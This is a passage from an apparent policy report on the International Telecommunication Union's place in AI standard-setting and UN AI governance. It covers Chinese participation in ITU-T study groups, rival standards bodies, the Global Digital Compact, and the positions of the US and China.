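| Lead rapporteurs | 48 (32%) | 23 (15%) | 7 (5%) | 152 |
| Editors | 1,560 (68%) | 239 (10%) | 61 (3%) | 2,286 |
| Editors in Study Group 21 | 451 (78%) | 52 (9%) | 18 (3%) | 581 |

Twenty years earlier, the positions were reversed. Between 2001 and 2004, Americans held 22 posts as chair or vice-chair in the ITU-T and 60 as rapporteur, while China had one vice-chair and three rapporteurs, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China. In its campaign brochure for the ITU Council, China (2026) reports 25 Chinese chairs or vice-chairs of ITU groups and more than 140 Chinese members.

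The raw numbers somewhat overstate China's influence. A Recommendation can have several editors, and the Japanese ministry notes that Chinese universities have been adding their names to joint contributions. China's three big telecom operators are its most active contributors, and most of what they submit is unrelated to foundation models.

American companies focused on other areas. Of the 186 US contributions, 140 went to the study group on optical and access networks and only 17 to Study Group 21. Meta had a part in five contributions and Google in four. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the list. Arnaud Taddei of Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's security study group, complained at the July summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Stokel-Walker quotes him as saying that his friends in China, by contrast, "have planned it, they have organized themselves".

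These participation figures show that Chinese organizations propose and write a large share of the ITU's standards. Showing control would require other evidence, such as cases where other members objected to a Chinese text and lost, or where foreign governments adopted one against their own interests. The chairman of Study Group 21, Noah Luo, works for Huawei, but its 11 vice-chairs come from 11 other countries, and an American representative of Nokia co-chairs the working party on AI with someone from China Telecom.

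However, China has a good deal of influence by default. On the fast route, silence counts as agreement, so a country or company that sends nobody to read the drafts lets them through. Western governments and companies could change this fairly cheaply, without any reform of the ITU, by joining the ITU-T's discussions and sending comments.

Moving AI standards from the ITU to another organization would not remove Chinese influence. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026) describes a meeting of China's AI standards committee at which CAICT reported on the ITU, Huawei on the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, and Alibaba on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards.

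### Facial recognition, 2019

Concern about Chinese standards at the ITU grew in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked draft standards for facial recognition and video surveillance that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing. The newspaper pointed out that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Critics feared that the drafts would help Chinese suppliers sell cameras there and would make intrusive surveillance seem normal. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) uses the facial recognition proposal as a case study of China's role in standard-setting.

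The leaked drafts were good evidence of what the companies wanted, but not of whether an ITU text later led any government to buy Chinese cameras or watch its citizens more closely. The ITU has continued to work on surveillance. In January 2025, Study Group 21 approved a standard for intelligent video surveillance of power grids and gave consent to two more on surveillance systems.

Few people in these discussions specialize in human rights. The Japanese ministry lists the organizations behind contributions from the six most active countries, and nearly all are companies, ministries, universities or technical institutes. The closest to rights organizations are UNICEF, with one contribution, and G3ict, with eight, which works on access to technology for disabled people. In 2023 Reinhard Scholl, an ITU standards official, said that the ITU's discussions of machine learning for communication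 networks "might be technical only", according to ITU News' *A critical moment for global AI governance*. That is defensible for a standard on routing calls, but the technical choices in facial recognition include how long to keep footage and whom to search for, which engineers should not decide alone.

### The ITU compared with ISO, IEC and IEEE

The ITU's best-known rival in AI standards is SC 42, the joint committee of ISO and IEC. It has already published standards on AI terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, so its work overlaps somewhat with the ITU's evaluation work. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) says she thinks SC 42 is the more promising of the two. She cites criticism that the ITU's weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants,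 including large US companies, left as a result. She also thinks the ITU's place in the UN makes its work more political. IEEE has a strong position in AI standards too, but its participants are disproportionately American.

The ITU has some advantages over ISO and IEC. Its finished Recommendations are free to download, whereas most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall, which matters to a small regulator or a start-up in a poor country. The ITU can also work quickly. F.748.44 took nine months, while Fort describes the ISO and IEC process as slow, with revisions typically every five years. Speed is useful in a field that changes as fast as AI, but it leaves critics less time to find mistakes.

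Developing countries take part in the ITU as full members, but membership is less useful to a government that cannot pay engineers to prepare for meetings. The Japanese ministry found that more experts from developing countries are becoming rapporteurs, but these countries are much less active on AI than on cities or telecom prices. Kenya and Tunisia each have a vice-chair in Study Group 21, but Mozambique made the most contributions there of any African country in 2025, with six, compared with China's 321.

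There is good evidence that people use some ITU standards. Readers have downloaded the standards on optical and access networks almost six million times since 2018, and the multimedia standards are also popular. The ministry concludes that the ITU-T is strongest in transmission networks and multimedia coding. The ITU-T's general AI standards are too new to have a comparable record.

Fort proposes matching the forum to the kind of standard. She rates a globally inclusive forum high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise, and would use it for subjects that need wide participation, such as how systems connect. She would leave safety thresholds for advanced models to a smaller group of like-minded states. This division seems sensible, although states outside the smaller group would have little reason to accept its thresholds.

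### Joint work with ISO and IEC

Cooperation between the three organizations works best in video and image coding, where companies have the same reason to agree as they do on telephone standards. Study Group 21 and a joint committee of ISO and IEC develop these standards together and publish the same text under both names. In January 2025 they finished the core of JPEG AI, which uses machine learning to compress images. About 400 people attend each meeting of their joint video team.

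On AI generally, cooperation has mostly meant sharing information. The three organizations lead a collaboration on detecting deepfakes, which released two papers in 2025. That July they also launched a shared database, which the UN's Global Digital Compact had called for, and it contained over 700 AI standards and reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). The total has since passed 870, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. If the database includes all 470 of the ITU's, they make up more than half of the total. IEEE supplied over 100, according to IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (2025).

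ISO, IEC and the ITU also hold an annual AI standards summit. The second, in South Korea in December 2025, adopted the Seoul Statement on developing international AI standards. The database makes duplicated work easier to spot, but neither it nor the statement lets one organization stop another from writing a rival standard. The editors of a new text still decide whether to consult their counterparts. The ITU's entry for F.748.77 lists contacts with SC 42 and IEEE, but its entry for F.748.44 lists no contacts.

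## The ITU's place in the UN's AI governance

The shared database of AI standards was one small result of an argument at the UN about who should coordinate work on AI. From 2023, member states had a broad choice between building new institutions around the Secretary-General in New York and relying on agencies that already worked on AI, mainly the ITU and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

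Guterres favoured new institutions. In the summer of 2023 he suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and that October he convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI to work out what the UN should do. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and they served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers.

### What the Advisory Body wanted

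The Advisory Body set out its first ideas that December in the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023). Its members drew lessons from existing organizations and grouped the ITU with ICAO and the IMO as bodies that set global standards. They thought AI had too many uses for the UN to copy any of these exactly. They also suggested using the ITU and UNESCO to make national AI rules more compatible, which goes well beyond anything in Resolution 214. But they thought existing agencies were not enough and wanted a "new organizational structure" to coordinate and supervise.

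*Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) describes a more detailed version of the plan, which the Advisory Body presented to member states on 25 March 2024. It included a scientific panel, an annual high-level meeting on AI governance, a $10 billion fund, a small AI office at UN headquarters and a technical forum outside the UN to harmonize AI standards. The forum would have moved standards coordination, the subject on which the ITU has its best claim, out of the UN. There was a practical case for this, since ISO, IEC and IEEE are not UN bodies and might not have wanted to work under one.

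The Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), brought standards back into the UN, though in a modest form. It counted 117 AI standards from the ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE by the middle of 2024, and complained that terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definitions. It proposed that the UN host an exchange to keep a register of standards and definitions, debate their merits and look for gaps, rather than write more standards itself. The four organizations could lead an annual summit. The database and summits that followed carry out part of this plan, but getting the organizations to agree on definitions is harder.

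To coordinate this work, the Advisory Body recommended an AI office in the Secretariat, the UN's central administration. The office would report to the Secretary-General and have links to the whole UN system "without being tied to one part of it", because AI would probably affect every kind of human activity. This is a good argument against putting the ITU in charge. The Advisory Body expected the ITU to contribute on standards, UNESCO on ethics, the human rights office on accountability and the disarmament office on military AI. If the ITU coordinated them all, a telecom agency would be directing other UN bodies' work on subjects it knows little about. The Advisory Body instead proposed a supporting role for the ITU, which would lend staff to the office and help lead a steering committee.

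The members did not recommend a new AI agency. They thought nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to inspect and enforce, and that governments had little desire to pay for it. If the risks became serious enough to justify one, they would draw on the IAEA, the chemical and biological weapons regimes, ICAO, the IMO and CERN. The ITU was no longer on the list, probably because such an agency would have to check whether states kept their promises.

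### The envoy, the agencies and the United States

Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat whom Guterres appointed as technology envoy in 2022, led the campaign for a central UN role. The agencies resisted, and diplomats told Lynch of a "turf war" in which the ITU and UNESCO argued that they already did what Gill was proposing. The ITU held an annual AI conference, and UNESCO had written ethical guidelines.

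A new office would strengthen the envoy and weaken the agencies' claim to lead, so each side had an interest in the answer it gave. The ITU counted 406 AI projects across the UN for 2024, but the Advisory Body found that no UN entity dealt with AI governance as a whole. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Lynch that too many functions were moving into the Secretary-General's own office, and that experience with the internet favoured decentralized governance.

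In April 2024 the Biden administration sided with the existing agencies. It sent other governments a confidential paper, which Lynch obtained, calling any new UN panels, funds or mechanisms for AI "premature". The administration wanted existing agencies to do more in their own fields. For example, the UN's food agency would look at AI and food security, and its weather agency at forecasting. The paper listed the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme among the bodies already helping countries to use AI.

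The United States saw the ITU's existing work mainly as a reason not to build anything new. It also denied that the UN system should be at the centre of international work on AI, so the paper was not an endorsement of the ITU as a centre. The United States wanted companies, scientists and civil society to take part, and much of the discussion to stay outside the UN.

### The Global Digital Compact

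Member states had to settle the matter in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). Its first draft, dated 1 April, recognized a "central role" for the UN in supporting AI governance. The draft included a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, an office for digital technology in the Secretariat, and a fund whose target had shrunk from $10 billion to $100 million.

The draft named the ITU in three places. It mentioned Giga, the ITU's project with UNICEF to connect schools to the internet, and gave AI for Good as an example of existing training efforts. It also listed the ITU with three other UN bodies that would help carry out the Compact. But on AI standards, it only called on standards organizations to work together, without naming any.

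Sweden and Zambia, which led the negotiations, softened the draft Global Digital Compact's language in May. According to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024), the aim changed from governing AI to enhancing its international governance. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports that more than ten states still objected to later wording, and that Russia attempted a last-minute amendment against UN interference in countries' internal affairs. Members adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024.

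The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, as adopted, affirms the ITU's "important role" in advancing connectivity and invites it to continue. The April draft had no such sentence. It is not clear which governments asked for it, though it fits the American preference for strengthening existing bodies. The sentence concerns internet access, which was already part of the ITU's work. For AI governance, the Compact created the scientific panel and the dialogue that the United States had called premature.

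### What the ITU received

The General Assembly later passed a resolution to set up the two new bodies, and neither side in the turf war got sole charge of them. Their joint secretariat consists of the ITU, UNESCO, Guterres's executive office and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates digital policy across the UN. The ITU also has a role in three other bodies or events.

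| Body or event | The ITU's part | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Shares the secretariat | Assess evidence and publish reports | Make policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Shares the secretariat | Let governments and others compare policies and look for common approaches | Bind governments or companies |
| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | Leads it with UNESCO | Coordinate the AI work of over 60 UN entities | Regulate anyone outside the UN |
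| AI for Good summit | Runs it | Bring people together and start new projects | Adopt standards |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Supplies the vice-chair | Give advice and publicity | Change the ITU's mandate |

The scientific panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. A week before the Dialogue opened, the panel published a preliminary report warning that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing abilities. The members are independent of the UN, though the ITU took an active part in selecting them and helps organize their meetings. This role can give the ITU influence over the panel's timetable or agenda, but no say over its findings.

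The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Organizations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, institutions and equipment) first. Most other groups put safety first.

The ITU is much better prepared for what the governments want. It runs a course in which participants draft five-year plans for AI governance, and the first session, in October 2025, drew people from 33 countries. In Lesotho, it is working with the UN's food agency on an open-source AI service that advises small farmers. The ITU has no comparable record on the safety of advanced models, and its main benchmark for such models does not test for dangerous capabilities.

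The ITU's influence over the Dialogue may also have peaked. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for the first session, which took place in Geneva, where the ITU is based, alongside the ITU's summit. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, close to the Secretary-General's staff.

The ITU comes closest to a coordinating role across the UN through the inter-agency group. The group has written ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI and helps to maintain a public directory of UN projects, whose number rose from 406 in 2024 to 729 in 2025. The General Assembly has also given it the job of mapping the UN's AI training programmes. This is useful because a ministry looking for help should not have to ask dozens of agencies in turn. However, the group coordinates only the UN's own activities, and governments and AI companies can ignore its work.

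### AI for Good and its commission

Of these, AI for Good gets the most public attention and has the least formal authority. More than 50 UN bodies support it. The July 2026 summit was part of a week of digital meetings that attracted over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). AI for Good has influence because it brings people together in person, where they may agree to start new work, as they did in 2026 with the focus group on AI agents.

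The AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting at the same summit. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, with Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair. The commissioners called for urgent action on trust and fair access to AI.

None of the commission's three leaders comes from civil society, which is a weakness in a body that talks about trust. One co-chair is from Salesforce, which sells AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in how governments and standards organizations treat them. This matters less because the commission can't make rules, but the ITU's name could still give a company's preferences extra weight.

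### Washington and Beijing

By 2026 the United States had moved from opposing a UN centre to opposing global AI governance of any kind. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, gave the White House's position in New Delhi that February: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He named the Global Dialogue as one of the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that AI governance must be local, and that international efforts either are symbolic or take away countries' independence.

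The Dialogue poses little threat to anyone's independence because its conclusions are not binding. The criticism that the Dialogue is symbolic is more serious, and its organizers can answer that criticism only by producing something that governments use.

In 2024 American diplomats could point to the ITU as an alternative to new institutions. The Trump administration objects to international AI governance itself, so moving it from New York to the ITU would not satisfy Washington. The ban that the United States proposed at Doha confirmed this. Kratsios also offered developing countries a rival source of help, including loans to buy American AI and a volunteer corps to help install it. He announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents five months before the ITU launched its focus group on the same subject.

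The administration does accept some international texts. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China, the EU and all the other G7 countries, after not signing the previous summit's statement in Paris. The administration seems willing to join a general declaration as long as it gives no institution new authority.

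China has taken almost the opposite position. At the start of the Compact talks in April 2024, a Chinese diplomat said the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance", with member states driving the process, according to Lynch. China presented this as a way to give poorer countries a say and better access to technology. Civil society groups feared that China and other authoritarian states were using the Compact to replace multistakeholder governance, in which engineers, companies and campaigners take part, with government control.

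The diplomat made the claim for the UN as a whole and did not single out the ITU. China's 2025 proposal for a separate World AI Cooperation Organization also suggests that it does not see the ITU as the natural centre, since the new body would compete for that role. As a founder, China could shape the new body's membership and agenda from the start, while at the ITU it has to work with an established mandate, an American Secretary-General and Western members who resist expansion. It can still use the ITU for technical standards, where Chinese companies and institutes already do much of the writing. China probably wants several venues, including the ITU.

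### Who gets a voice

The best argument for working through the UN is that most countries are left out of the alternatives. The Advisory Body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group but none of the 29 in the group of Western states. People in the excluded countries also use AI systems and are affected when those systems fail.

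The ITU's broad membership is a reason to prefer the UN to the G7, but not to prefer the ITU to other UN bodies. UNESCO also has 194 member states, and every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly. The ITU's more practical strengths are that it has companies among its members, a working process for writing standards and staff who train regulators. These are good reasons to give it a share of the work, but they do not show that it should direct the rest.

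A government that cannot prepare for a meeting also gains less from having a seat at it. The UN General Assembly has acknowledged that many developing countries face financial, technical and institutional barriers to taking part in digital policy-making. Paying for advisers and travel might increase these countries' influence more than creating another forum with equal seats.

Universal bodies are slow, partly because so many governments have to agree before work can start. In December 2023 the Advisory Body thought it would take six to twelve months to establish a regular scientific assessment of AI, but the panel's preliminary report appeared about two and a half years later. The Advisory Body also went from wanting an assessment every six months to asking, in its final report, for one a year. This pace is tolerable for training courses, but a report warning about new AI capabilities can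 be out of date before governments discuss it.

The Dialogue is more open to civil society than the ITU's own conferences. Campaigners, academics and companies made submissions and took part in the Geneva meeting, whereas they can only observe at a Plenipotentiary. If governments moved the Dialogue's work into the ITU's formal processes, these groups would be less able to take part. The Dialogue's openness does not guarantee that governments will listen, and the fact that governments ranked safety differently from these groups suggests that they may not on some subjects.

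Governments can share evidence, agree on terms and train officials without the United States, a leading AI power, but they cannot expect a UN agreement to restrain the most advanced American models if Washington rejects it. The UN AI Advisory Body accepted in 2023 that the UN could not govern AI alone and should not try to.

Other countries have some leverage. Kratsios said that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. Governments acting together could require companies to follow safety rules to reach those customers, much as Trager and colleagues propose. They could use the Dialogue to work out a common position, but each would have to pass and enforce its own law.
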